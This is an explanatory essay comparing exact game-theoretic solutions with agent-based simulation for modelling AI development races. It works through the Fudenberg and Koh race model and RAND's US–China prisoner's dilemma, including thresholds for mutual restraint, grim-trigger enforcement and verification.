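# Exact game-theoretic solutions and agent-based scenario simulation in modelling AI governance

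## Two ways to model a technology race

Formal models of AI governance describe, in simplified mathematics or computer code, how AI developers and governments might act toward one another. People who advise on AI policy use two kinds. In game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, analysts reduce a race to a few rivals and derive exactly what rational ones would do. In agent-based simulation, they write a computer program in which many different actors each follow rules, then examine the outcomes of thousands of runs.

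Both methods address the same problem. A company or country that develops AI can go faster or take more care, and how much it gains from taking care depends partly on whether its rivals do the same. Racing means developing AI as fast as possible, while pacing means holding development to the speed at which safety work advances. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, an AI developer, called for pacing. The heads of several rival firms backed the idea, and over 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools that pacing would need. Critics warned that intervention might mainly protect incumbent firms. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts the episode and names one obstacle, the worry at each firm that its competitors would keep racing while it held back.

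Governments can change the terms of such a race and are already trying to. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), whose two-country model the next section solves, cites American export controls and investment restrictions and similar initiatives in China and the European Union. At the end of September 2026 the White House took a softer approach, making a voluntary deal with six firms on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the deal as telling the firms to press ahead and police themselves.

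No race to advanced AI has ended, so analysts can't use past outcomes to tell whether a binding rule would have done more. Arms races and patent races are analogies at best. Analysts instead write down assumptions and work out what follows from them, either by solving a game exactly or by running an agent-based simulation.

Both approaches are older than their application to AI governance. Economists built exact models of patent races from the late 1970s on. Thomas Schelling contributed to both approaches. In 1960 he argued that rivals who share an interest in avoiding a bad outcome can restrain one another, and in 1971 he published a model of racial segregation. Epstein counts that model as a pioneering case of agent-based work in *Agent-Based Computational Models and Generative Social Science* (2006, first published in 1999), though Schelling did the early experiments without a computer.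 In 2016, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman applied the exact approach to AI with a model of how the value of arriving first can weaken safety incentives. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026) already uses an equilibrium model of a race to analyse the White House accord.

### The parts of a game

In game theory, a *game* is a formal description of players, the actions open to them, what they know, and the payoff each gets from every combination of actions. Fudenberg and Koh study a game between two AI firms. At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed between zero (a pause) and one (racing), and each can see how capable the other's AI has become. Safety research advances at a fixed speed $g$ between zero and one. No disaster can happen while the more capable firm's AI is at or below the level that safety research has reached. Above that level, a disaster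 may strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits.

A *payoff* is what a player ends up with, on whatever scale the modeller thinks the player cares about. Here it is expected future profit, with later profit counting for less. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability at rate $\alpha$ and falls with its rival's at a smaller rate $\beta$, so when the two race side by side, both firms' profits grow at rate $\alpha-\beta$.

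A *strategy* is a complete plan for every situation that could arise, such as "race whenever behind, and when level with the rival go no faster than safety research". A *best response* is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against a given rival strategy. If a rival firm will race regardless, the best response may be to race too. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Two firms that each race because the other does can be in a Nash equilibrium, even if both would prefer that neither raced.

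Some arithmetic gives the flavour of an exact solution. Take the simplest version of the game, where the risk of disaster above the safety level is a constant $\lambda$ per year, and let $r$ be the yearly discount rate. Two firms start level with each other and exactly at the safety level. If they pace forever, their profits grow at $g(\alpha-\beta)$ with no risk at all, and the whole stream is worth

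$$\frac{1}{r-g(\alpha-\beta)}$$

times current yearly profit. If they race forever, profits grow at the full $\alpha-\beta$, but the risk of disaster works like extra discounting, and the stream is worth

$$\frac{1}{r-(\alpha-\beta)+\lambda}.$$

When the two are compared, $r$ cancels. Pacing is worth more to both firms exactly when $\lambda>(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, meaning the yearly risk exceeds the yearly profit growth they give up. As a hypothetical example, if joint racing makes profits grow 10% a year and safety research moves at half speed, the break-even risk is 5% a year.

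This condition only shows when both firms would gain from pacing together. One of them might still gain by breaking away. Fudenberg and Koh test for this using a stricter form of Nash equilibrium, in which plans depend only on the current state of the race and must remain best responses from every state. They divide the *parameter space*, meaning all the combinations of values that the model's inputs may take, into regions with different equilibria. Where the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium, but permanent pacing by two firms that are level in the race is not. Where the risk is high, their pacing strategies form an equilibrium and racing does not. In between, both are equilibria. These results are *exact solutions*, meaning equilibria, or conditions for them, derived by proof or formula for every case that meets the model's assumptions.

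### Agents, runs and scenarios

An *agent-based model* is a computer model in which many actors follow stated rules, and the analyst runs it to find the overall outcome. For example, a simulation might include twenty AI labs, each with its own budget and its own guess about the danger. One lab's rule might be to cut safety spending whenever a competitor released a better AI model in the previous quarter. A regulator might audit three labs a year. The program simulates the race month by month. The analyst doesn't solve for an equilibrium, but may see in the results that the labs settled into one.

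A *structural assumption* is a choice about a model's form, such as whether the labs move in turn or all at once, or whether there is a regulator. Games and simulations both rest on such assumptions. A *scenario* is one full set of parameter values and structural assumptions, such as twenty labs, a 10% yearly risk and published audits. A *run* is one execution of the program with fixed parameter values and one sequence of random draws. It produces a single made-up history, for example one in which the seventh lab has an accident in month 40. Repeating a scenario with fresh random draws produces a different history each time.

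Analysts usually run many scenarios because of *deep uncertainty*, where the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities of its inputs. Two advisers might disagree about whether the yearly risk is 1% or 20%, and also about whether the danger comes from the most advanced lab, as in Fudenberg and Koh's game, or from careless laggards. Averaging these two accounts of the danger would mean little, so analysts who practise exploratory modelling run both, and many more, and look for policies that work reasonably well across them.

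### What a proof covers and what a run covers

A proof covers every case within a narrow set of assumptions, while a simulation can use much wider assumptions but covers only the cases that somebody ran.

An analyst without the formulas above could simulate the racing firms instead, assuming a 10% yearly risk of disaster, a 15% discount rate and 10% profit growth. Each firm collects about 1.9 times its current yearly profit in a run where disaster comes after two years, and about 12.6 times in a run where it comes after twenty. Over many thousands of runs, the average settles near 6.7, compared with 10 for pacing. This average is correct, but only for these assumptions, so the analyst would have to run the program again to learn about a 4% risk. One line of algebra also proves that the discount rate has no effect on which course is better, which no number of runs could establish.

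If the model has a third firm, each firm can misjudge the risk, and managers copy whichever rival did best last year, the formulas no longer apply, and quite possibly nobody can derive new ones. The simulation needs a few more lines of code. *The Philosophy and Epistemology of Simulation* (Grüne-Yanoff and Weirich, 2010) makes the general point that a written solution lets one be certain how a model will behave under any circumstances, but only simple models can be solved this way. Simulations can be very complex. The paper cites a simulation of a smallpox outbreak that uses a model of Portland, Oregon, with about 181,000 locations and a list of when each inhabitant enters and leaves them.

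Despite that difference, the two methods are more alike than they appear. A computer generates even its "random" numbers by a fixed procedure, so the result of a run follows strictly from the program and its inputs. Epstein concludes that each run is a deduction, and that the results of many runs could be called a distribution of theorems.

A valid deduction can still reach a false conclusion if its premises are wrong. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a Prisoner's Dilemma between the United States and China, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. The dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Fudenberg and Koh's game cannot produce this result because firms in it choose only their speed and have no way to sabotage each other. Both derivations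 may be correct, but deciding which one describes the United States and China requires evidence about the two countries, which more mathematics cannot provide.

### Growing an outcome

The case for simulation is partly practical, but Epstein makes a bolder claim: "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence." On this view, an explanation of a social fact must show how many differing actors, with limited information and limited ability to calculate, could produce it by interacting without central direction. The method is to program such actors on a computer, let them interact by simple rules, and see whether the pattern appears.

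Proving that an arrangement is a Nash equilibrium arguably explains why it persists, but Epstein objects that it does not explain how anyone got there. In the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's parameter space, for example, racing and pacing are both equilibria. The theorem explains why firms that pace would go on pacing, but not how firms that now race would come to stop.

Epstein's motto disqualifies a set of rules that fails to grow a pattern, but he is careful to treat one that succeeds as only a candidate explanation. For example, a well-known algorithm draws a convincing fern by starting with the tip, adding a few outer branches and then a chunk of root, and returning to the tip, which is not how ferns grow. Two quite different sets of rules may also produce the same pattern, and researchers then have to find out, perhaps by experiment, which rules people really follow.

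Where a historical record exists, modellers can use it to do some of this sorting. The Artificial Anasazi project simulated five centuries of households choosing homes and farm plots by simple rules in a reconstructed Arizona valley, starting in AD 800. The model reproduced the main turning points, including a crash around 1300, but it generally overestimated the population and never produced the complete abandonment that occurred. This mismatch suggested that the valley could still have fed people and that something else drove them out. Simulations of AI races have no comparable record to be tested against.

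The survey article *Agent-Based Models* (2014), by Scott de Marchi and Scott Page, is less combative and presents agent-based modelling as a complement to deduction. In a typical game-theoretic model, the players optimise and the modeller solves for an equilibrium. In an agent-based model, the actors may optimise or follow rules of thumb documented by cognitive scientists, and the system may come to rest, cycle or never settle. Because of this freedom, modellers have to check robustness by rerunning the model with different values and rules to see whether the result holds.

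### The game theorist's reply

Binmore's 1998 review of *The Complexity of Cooperation*, a book by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, is about how badly things can go without those checks. Axelrod had become famous for a computer tournament in which 63 strategies played the Prisoner's Dilemma against one another repeatedly. The winner was tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last move. An AI firm that paces for as long as its rival paces is doing something similar. Axelrod next simulated evolution, with successful strategies growing more common in each generation. Tit-for-tat became the most common, and many readers concluded that it is the best way to play such games in general.

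Binmore, a game theorist, goes through what happened when others looked harder. Tit-for-tat ended up with only a little more than a sixth of the population. When Bruce Linster tried all the possible starting mixtures of the 63 strategies, it came out on top about a quarter of the time. When he started instead from a basic set of very simple strategies, the usual winner was one that cooperates until the first betrayal and then punishes forever. Axelrod had even simulated the wrong game by accident, a version with a fixed end, in which players at a Nash equilibrium never cooperate at all. (This turned out not to matter, because none of the 63 entries exploited the ending.)

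Binmore argues that theory would have helped from the outset. If a simulation of this kind converges, it can only do so on one of the Nash equilibria of the underlying game, and there are many. The useful question is therefore which starting points lead to which equilibrium, and a handful of runs cannot answer it. When Binmore and two colleagues studied a simple bargaining game in this way, they ran half a million simulations and found that ten decimal places of accuracy were too few. Binmore dismisses Axelrod's simulation evidence as having "only rhetorical value", but credits Axelrod with drawing game theorists' attention to evolution as a way of choosing among equilibria. That idea is central to evolutionary game theory, which examines what strategies spread when players copy the more successful ones more often.

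Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt Axelrod's simulation of how social norms arise and found that they could get the opposite results by running it for longer or slightly changing some of the parameters.

Economists' distrust of simulation goes further than this, and Lehtinen and Kuorikoski (2007), in *Computing the Perfect Model*, find some of it justified. A published theorem states the conditions under which it holds, whereas a simulation produces a set of separate numerical results. Other people's code is very hard to check, and two programming mistakes can cancel each other out and stay hidden for years. Different parameter values can also yield the same outcome, which makes it hard to say what caused it. But Lehtinen and Kuorikoski don't think these problems justify rejecting the method, and they see no reason to trust a table of simulated values less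 than a formula if it contains essentially the same information. They suspect the remaining distrust comes from a feeling among economists that you understand a result only if you can derive it yourself.

They are right about small models, I think most game theorists would concede, but the argument weakens quickly with size.

A table of simulation results is easy to read when only two inputs vary, but ten inputs with ten possible values each make ten billion scenarios, and no analyst will run or read them all. Grüne-Yanoff and Weirich raise a related objection to Epstein's claim that computation is deduction. They argue that relying on a chain of steps no human could follow is different from relying on a proof that a human can follow. A game theorist asked why pacing fails can answer with an inequality, while a simulator has to rerun the model, changing one input at a time until they find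 the cause.

The two methods can also check each other. Lehtinen and Kuorikoski describe a simulated stock market by LeBaron, Arthur and Palmer, who first derived the equilibrium for a simplified case in which all traders are alike, then simulated traders who each kept a set of forecasting rules and discarded the worst. When the traders revised their rules slowly, the market behaved much as it would in the derived equilibrium. When they revised them quickly, the market never settled, and it showed several features of real markets that standard theory had struggled to explain. The match in the slow case is some evidence that the turbulence in the fast case was not just a programming error.

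## Solving a two-country race exactly

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can change speed at any moment, and solving the game takes advanced mathematics. Abraham and colleagues, writing for RAND, an American policy research organisation, simplify the race enough to solve it with school algebra. Their players are two countries, with the United States and China in mind. The prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could replace human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance.

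### The payoff table

Each country chooses once between a baseline and an accelerated programme, without knowing the other's choice. The baseline is roughly pacing. The accelerated programme is racing, since it gains speed by moving resources away from risk mitigation. Neither is a pause, so two countries that choose the baseline both keep trying to build AGI. By assumption, exactly one country will succeed.

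The winner receives $A$, and the other country receives $B$, the benefit of adopting AGI that someone else built. Countries on the same programme have equal chances of winning. When only one accelerates, the baseline country wins with probability $x < 1/2$. If either country accelerates, both lose $c$ when AGI arrives, because misuse, loss of control over the AI or a war between great powers would hurt everyone.

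Each country's expected payoff follows directly:

| | Rival on baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Choose baseline | $0.5A+0.5B$ | $xA+(1-x)B-c$ |
| Accelerate | $(1-x)A+xB-c$ | $0.5A+0.5B-c$ |

As a hypothetical example, let $A=100$, $B=20$ and $x=0.2$. Before any cost, two countries on the same programme each expect 60. A lone accelerator expects 84, which is 0.8 × 100 plus 0.2 × 20, and a lone baseline country expects 36. With a cost of 10, the payoffs are as follows, with Country 1's first in each pair:

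| $c=10$ | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1: baseline | 60, 60 | 26, 74 |
| Country 1: accelerated | 74, 26 | 50, 50 |

If Country 2 stays on baseline, Country 1 gets 74 by accelerating and 60 by staying on baseline. If Country 2 accelerates, Country 1 gets 50 by accelerating and 26 by staying on baseline. Accelerating is better either way, which makes it a *dominant* strategy. Country 2 faces the same payoffs, so both accelerate and get 50 each, although they would get 60 each if both stayed on baseline.

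This is a prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied the game at RAND in 1950, when they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). The mathematician Albert Tucker later came up with the story about two prisoners.

Raising the cost to 30 changes the game:

| $c=30$ | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
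|---|---|---|
| Country 1: baseline | 60, 60 | 6, 54 |
| Country 1: accelerated | 54, 6 | 30, 30 |

Against a baseline rival, holding back now yields a payoff of 60, and accelerating yields only 54. Against an accelerating rival, accelerating still yields more, 30 compared with 6. This makes it a *coordination game* with two Nash equilibria, one in which both countries hold back and one in which both accelerate. A country no longer gains by accelerating while the other holds back, but each has to be fairly sure that the other will hold back before it does the same.

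### Where the threshold comes from

Subtracting one row of the first table from the other gives the general result. Against a baseline rival, a country that accelerates gains

$$(0.5-x)(A-B)-c.$$

Accelerating raises a country's chance of winning by $(0.5-x)$, and $(A-B)$ is the difference in value between winning and losing. If the product of these two terms exceeds $c$, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If $c$ exceeds the product, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both equilibria. In the example the product is 0.3 × 80 = 24, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma at a cost of 10 and has both equilibria at a cost of 30.

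Against a rival that accelerates, the gain from accelerating is $(0.5-x)(A-B)$, which doesn't depend on $c$. The rival's acceleration already imposes that cost on both countries, and holding back doesn't reduce it. A larger $c$ can therefore make mutual restraint an equilibrium, but it can't stop mutual acceleration from being one. If $c$ is 70, mutual acceleration leaves each country at −10, worse than the zero each would get if nobody built AGI. It is still an equilibrium, because a country that held back alone would get −34. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models the timing of deployment, calls the equivalent region in its own game the "suicide region", where players race despite expecting a loss.

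When the cost $c$ is 30, restraint gains a country 6 if its rival also holds back and loses it 24 if the rival accelerates, so restraint is worth it only if the chance that the rival holds back is above 24/30, or 80%. In general, the chance has to exceed the threshold, here 24, divided by $c$. A country that has no idea what its rival will do, and so treats the two choices as equally likely, would hold back only if $c$ were above 48. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same problem in the stag hunt, a coordination game in which two hunters can bring down a stag together or each settle for a hare. When hare is the better choice against a partner equally likely to choose either, game theorists call both hunting hare the *risk-dominant* equilibrium. In this example, restraint is stable but acceleration is risk-dominant when $c$ is between 24 and 48.

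Much of the public argument about the AI race is about which of the two games it is. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call a race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, call mutual restraint the rational choice for each state. In the RAND model, both claims hold only if $c$ is above the threshold.

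Katzke and Futerman's reason is that the assumptions that make racing attractive, such as a decisive military advantage for the winner, also make it extremely dangerous. That seems right, but a decisive advantage also widens the gap between $A$ and $B$, and the threshold rises with the gap. If the cost is a fixed share of that gap, the gap cancels out, and with $x=0.2$ restraint is an equilibrium only if the share is above 30%. An argument for restraint therefore has to show that the danger of racing is large compared with the difference between winning and losing, not only that the stakes are enormous.

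### Waiting for AGI to arrive

A one-time choice poorly represents a race that may last years, so in the second version of the model the countries choose a programme in every round. With probability $p$ the round ends without AGI and the race continues. Otherwise AGI arrives, one country wins, and the payoffs above apply. The average wait is two rounds at $p=0.5$ and ten at $p=0.9$.

Rounds without AGI also bring in money, from ordinary AI products. Each country earns $C$ if both are on baseline and $D$ if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it earns $F$ and the baseline country earns $E$. When each country must stick to one programme until AGI arrives, mutual baseline is an equilibrium if

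$$\frac{1-p}{p}\Big[(0.5-x)(A-B)-c\Big]<C-F.$$

With a cost of 10, the bracket is 14. At $p=0.5$, baseline would have to earn 14 more per round than lone acceleration to offset the temptation. At $p=0.9$, it would have to earn only about 1.6 more, because the difference accumulates over an average of nine rounds of waiting.

Abraham and colleagues list a high $p$ among the things that make cooperation easier, but their formula supports this only when baseline earns more than accelerating in the meantime. If accelerating brings products to market sooner, so that $F$ is larger than $C$, a long wait makes restraint harder to sustain. At a cost of 30, restraint holds against a lone accelerator's advantage of almost 6 per round when $p=0.5$, but less than 0.7 when $p=0.9$. If the interim earnings are equal, $p$ drops out and the condition is again $c>24$.

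### The grim trigger

So far neither country can respond to what the other does. Suppose instead that both promise to stay on baseline, but if either accelerates, both will accelerate from the next round until AGI arrives. Game theorists call this strategy *grim trigger* because the punishment is permanent. John Nash described it in comments on a draft of Flood's report and noted that it is an equilibrium when a game has no fixed end.

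To see whether the promise holds, compare keeping it with breaking it once. Keep the interim earnings equal for now, so that they drop out. A country that keeps the promise gets 60. A country that breaks it gets a lone accelerator's payoff if AGI happens to arrive in that very round. If AGI doesn't arrive, the rival starts accelerating too and the advantage is gone, though the cost of a reckless race remains. At a cost of 10:

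- With $p=0.5$, breaking the promise is worth 0.5 × 74 + 0.5 × 50 = 62, so it pays to cheat.
- With $p=0.9$, it is worth 0.1 × 74 + 0.9 × 50 = 52.4, so it doesn't.

The general condition for restraint is

$$c>(1-p)(0.5-x)(A-B),$$

which comes to 12 at $p=0.5$ and 2.4 at $p=0.9$. A cost of 10, which made the one-shot game a prisoner's dilemma, is enough to support restraint when AGI is probably still many rounds away. The threat is also believable. Once one country accelerates, the other does better by accelerating as well, so carrying out the punishment is in its own interest. Mutual acceleration from the first round is still an equilibrium too.

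Interim earnings can upset this. With them included, the condition becomes

$$c+\frac{p}{1-p}(C-D)>(1-p)(0.5-x)(A-B)+p(F-D).$$

If two baseline countries earn more per round than two accelerating ones, a high enough $p$ always makes restraint possible. The paper emphasizes this case, but the opposite seems at least as likely. When two accelerating countries earn more, a longer wait gives them more to lose by holding back. Suppose they earn 1 more per round than two baseline countries, and a lone accelerator earns the same as an accelerating pair. At $p=0.9$, this raises the cost needed for restraint from 2.4 to 11.4, and at $p=0.99$ the cost needed is above 99.

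Grim trigger also depends on each side noticing when the other cheats. The formula above assumes that a country discovers cheating after one round. If discovery takes $n$ rounds, the cheater has $n$ chances to win AGI with an advantage, and $(1-p)$ in the formula becomes $(1-p^n)$. With a cost of 10 and $p=0.9$, restraint holds if the delay is five rounds but fails if it is six. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, a later study with a richer model that allows covert cheating, concludes that a state can't prove it is complying if even its own government can't see what its AI industry is doing. It therefore recommends registries of computing power, licensing and audits of facilities as groundwork for any deal between rivals.

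That study also finds that verification is less effective when AGI appears close, because little time remains to punish a cheat. The simple formula gives the same result, since the required cost climbs back to 24 as $p$ falls towards zero. Restraint can fail long before then. With a cost of 10, a country gains by cheating in any round where $p$ is below about 0.58. If both countries know the date when $p$ will fall that far, both expect a race from that date whatever they do. The threat of punishment then cannot deter cheating in the round before, so both accelerate in that round too, and the same reasoning runs back to the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this unravelling for repeated games in general, and calls it implausible that real players could calculate such a date or be sure that their opponents had done so. In the AGI race, not knowing the timeline may help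 make an agreement possible.

### What the exact answer buys

An analyst who doubts the inputs can sample thousands of values and count how often $c$ exceeds the threshold, but the formula gives the direction of each input's effect without sampling.

Raising $c$ favours restraint, and so does raising $x$, which makes acceleration less effective at winning. Raising $x$ from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers the threshold from 24 to 8. The threshold depends on $A$ and $B$ only through the gap between them, so a credible promise to share the benefits of AGI favours restraint, as a greater fear of disaster does. With a cost of 10, a loser's payoff above about 67 would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. If losing were better than winning, perhaps because latecomers can copy the leader's work and avoid its mistakes, the threshold would be negative and holding back would be dominant.

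The threshold is also never more than half of $A-B$, because $x$ can't be less than zero. An adviser who believes that the harm from a reckless race would exceed half the gap between winning and losing can therefore rule out a prisoner's dilemma without estimating $x$, provided the other assumptions hold.

Readers can check the reasoning line by line, and doing so reveals two small mistakes in the appendix by Abraham and colleagues. They cite the wrong pair of inequalities as proof that acceleration is dominant. They also say that the model can become a game of chicken, in which each country wants to do the opposite of the other, if $x$ is above one half and $B$ is larger than $A$. Under these conditions, the payoff table gives no game of chicken for any positive $c$. Neither mistake affects the main result.

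Nobody has measured $c$ on the same scale as $A-B$, though, and the authors don't try to.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one country develops AGI, that the countries are identical and share the same beliefs about the danger, and that one accelerating country causes the full cost $c$. They say that changing any of these assumptions could change the game, and the payoff table makes it easy to work out how.

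Start with unequal costs. Suppose Country 1 would lose 10 from a reckless race and Country 2 would lose 30, perhaps because Country 1 can shield itself better:

| $c_1=10$, $c_2=30$ | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1: baseline | 60, 60 | 26, 54 |
| Country 1: accelerated | 74, 6 | 50, 30 |

Country 1 accelerates whatever Country 2 does. Country 2 would hold back if Country 1 did, but it can work out that Country 1 won't, so it accelerates and gets 30 instead of 6. Mutual acceleration is the only equilibrium, although both countries prefer mutual restraint. Raising Country 2's cost to 1,000 would not change this, because that cost has no effect on Country 1's incentives. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium only if *both* costs are above 24, so the outcome depends on the lower cost, and averaging the two is misleading.

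The same table applies if the danger is equal but the two governments disagree about it and know that they disagree. Restraint is less likely when their beliefs are private. Suppose a country puts the cost at 30 and thinks there is a 25% chance that its rival puts it at 10. A rival with that lower estimate would certainly accelerate, so the chance that the rival holds back is at most 75%, below the 80% needed for the country to hold back too. The country therefore accelerates, even if its rival shares its fears and would have held back.

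A fixed $c$ is questionable too, because two reckless programmes are probably more dangerous than one. Suppose a lone accelerator causes a cost of 10 and two accelerators cause a cost of 40. Mutual acceleration then gives each country 20, less than the 26 it would get by holding back against an accelerating rival. This is a game of chicken. It has two pure-strategy equilibria, in which one country accelerates and the other holds back, and each government would rather be the one that accelerates.

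*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites the RAND model and relaxes several assumptions at once. It models a race to superintelligence between a leader and a laggard. The risk of catastrophe depends on who wins. It is 15% if the winner raced and zero if the winner paused to maximise safety. A safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe is a loss of $C$, which is unrelated to the interim earnings above.

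In their case where the winner gets everything and the stronger side usually prevails, a mutual pause between two evenly matched countries is an equilibrium once $C$ is above about 1.6. Once $C$ is above about 8.9, pausing is the best choice even against a rival that races. That can't happen in the RAND model, where one accelerating country is enough to cause all the harm. In this model, a country that pauses may still win, and there is no catastrophe if it does.

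If the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both countries follow the same policy, and $C$ is 2, the leader does best to pause even if the laggard races. The laggard does best to race, because racing against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome Subversion. A model that treats the countries as identical, with one shared threshold, cannot represent it.

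The assumption that someone always builds AGI matters as well. A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, replaces the baseline programme with a real pause, so that if neither side builds, nothing happens and both get zero. A side that builds alone is certain to finish first, and then either wins or destroys everyone. The race stops being a prisoner's dilemma when the probability of doom is above

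$$\frac{W}{W+D},$$

where $W$ is the value of winning and $D$ is the size of the loss from doom. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance is enough. The payoff from *losing* the race, which matters a great deal in the RAND model, doesn't appear in this threshold. When both sides pause, nobody is exposed to losing, so the only temptation is the prize itself. Two simple models thus disagree about whether fear of a rival's victory can turn a coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma, and the disagreement comes down to whether an agreement would stop AGI or only slow it.

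Another assumption in the RAND model is that the countries choose simultaneously. If Country 1 instead chooses first and Country 2 sees that choice, the outcome depends on the cost. At a cost of 30, Country 2 does best by matching Country 1. It gets 60 rather than 54 if both hold back, and 30 rather than 6 if both accelerate. Country 1 can therefore hold back safely, and both get 60 without needing trust or a treaty. At a cost of 10, Country 2 accelerates whatever Country 1 does, and Country 1, knowing this, accelerates too.

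## Richer exact models and what equilibrium leaves open

In the RAND game, a country picks a programme and keeps it for at least a round. Real developers adjust as they go and watch one another. Fudenberg and Koh's race model includes both features and still has an exact solution, though solving it required some strong assumptions.

### A race in continuous time

As described earlier, each firm chooses a speed between zero and one, and disaster can strike only while the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, which advances at a fixed speed $g$. Fudenberg and Koh call the higher of the two capability levels the *capability frontier* and the level that safety research has reached the *safety threshold*. The danger depends only on $D$, the distance by which the frontier exceeds the threshold. When $D$ is positive, disaster strikes at the rate

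$$\lambda(D)=\lambda_0+\phi(D).$$

This rate is the *hazard*, the chance of disaster per unit of time given that none has happened yet. The first term is a jump at the threshold, and the second may grow with distance, though never at an increasing rate. A firm that pauses above the threshold stays exposed until safety research catches up.

Until a disaster occurs, a firm with capability $A_1$ and a rival at $A_2$ earns profit at the rate $e^{\alpha A_1-\beta A_2}$, where $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$. In one of the paper's examples, $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$, $g=1/2$ and the discount rate is $r=3$. The unit of time is arbitrary, and the numbers look more natural if one unit is twenty years. Developing at full speed then raises a firm's annual profit growth by 10 percentage points and lowers its rival's by 5, and firms discount future profit at 15% a year.

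In this example the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to distance, so there is no single risk figure to compare with the growth rates. Fudenberg and Koh therefore calculate an *effective hazard*, the constant hazard under which a race from the threshold would be worth exactly as much to the firms as it is under the rising one. Here it is 0.9, or 4.5% a year.

Two cutoffs matter, and both measure the growth that a firm gives up by slowing from full speed to the speed of safety research. The lower one, $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, is the break-even risk worked out earlier for two firms that slow down together, and it comes to 2.5% a year in the example. A firm that slows down alone loses more, because its rival's progress goes on eating into its profits at full speed. It gives up $(1-g)\alpha$, or 5% a year. The paper's first theorem compares the effective hazard with these two losses:

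- Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium has two firms that start level at the threshold pacing forever.
- From $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ to $(1-g)\alpha$, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above $(1-g)\alpha$, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

"Equilibrium" here means the strict kind described earlier, which game theorists call a *Markov perfect equilibrium*.

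### One slowdown, two results

At 4.5% a year, the example falls in the middle region. Suppose the leader is exactly at the threshold and its rival is 0.1 behind, which is two years of full-speed work. If the leader slows to the speed of safety research while the rival races, the rival catches up in four years. The leader's profit stays flat during that time, since its own progress adds as much as the rival's takes away. After discounting, the four years are worth 0.150 times the leader's initial rate of profit, and anything after that counts for 0.549 of its value.

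If the rival keeps racing after it draws level, the leader has to resume racing too, and a level race is worth 0.3448. Slowing down is then worth 0.150 + 0.549 × 0.3448, or 0.3396. Racing from the start is worth 0.3448, so slowing down against this rival is a mistake.

If the rival starts pacing once it draws level, the future is worth 0.4 instead and the total is about 0.370, so slowing down beats racing. The two cases differ only in the rival's later behaviour, and each expectation about that behaviour supports an equilibrium.

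But a leader who slows down loses about 1.5% if its rival doesn't reciprocate and gains about 7% if it does. On these figures, slowing down is worth trying if the chance of reciprocity is above roughly 17%. In the RAND example with a cost of 30, the equivalent threshold was 80%. The difference arises mostly because a firm that can watch its rival can go back to racing as soon as restraint fails, having lost only a small lead.

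If the rival is more than about six years behind, the leader loses more by waiting for it than pacing is worth, so the leader prefers to race forever, even against a rival that would reciprocate. The firms' starting point also matters. With a constant hazard of 4.5% a year, two equally advanced firms that are already above the threshold will wait for safety research if it can catch up within about two and a half years. If it needs longer, they race forever under the same equilibrium plan, so a pacing equilibrium can exist in a race where neither firm ever paces.

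Fudenberg and Koh also work out what moves the boundaries. Greater danger favours pacing, as does greater patience unless the hazard is constant. Faster safety research also favours pacing. Although it makes racing safer, its larger effect is to reduce what is lost by holding back. If safety research moves at 90% of full speed, the two cutoffs drop from 2.5% and 5% a year to 0.5% and 1%.

If the hazard is constant, speeding up safety research enough therefore always eliminates the racing equilibrium. The equilibrium may persist however fast safety research becomes if the hazard starts at zero and grows with distance from the threshold, because faster research also keeps racing firms closer to the threshold. No one has measured which shape the hazard of advanced AI has.

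### What the proof required

Fudenberg and Koh had to assume all of the following:

- There are two firms, and each cares only about its own profits. A disaster ends those profits and costs the firm nothing more. If firms also counted the harm to everyone else, pacing would be easier to sustain.
- Safety research advances at a fixed speed whatever the firms do. They can't pay to speed it up.
- Only the frontier is dangerous, so a careless laggard adds no risk.
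- Development has no direct cost, and profits follow the exponential formula above. This keeps the problem small, because only the distance $D$ and the gap between the firms then matter.
- Firms discount the future at a rate above $\alpha-\beta$. Otherwise a race with no disaster would have infinite value.
- Each firm sees the other's capability immediately. (The paper relaxes this one, and finds that hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain.)

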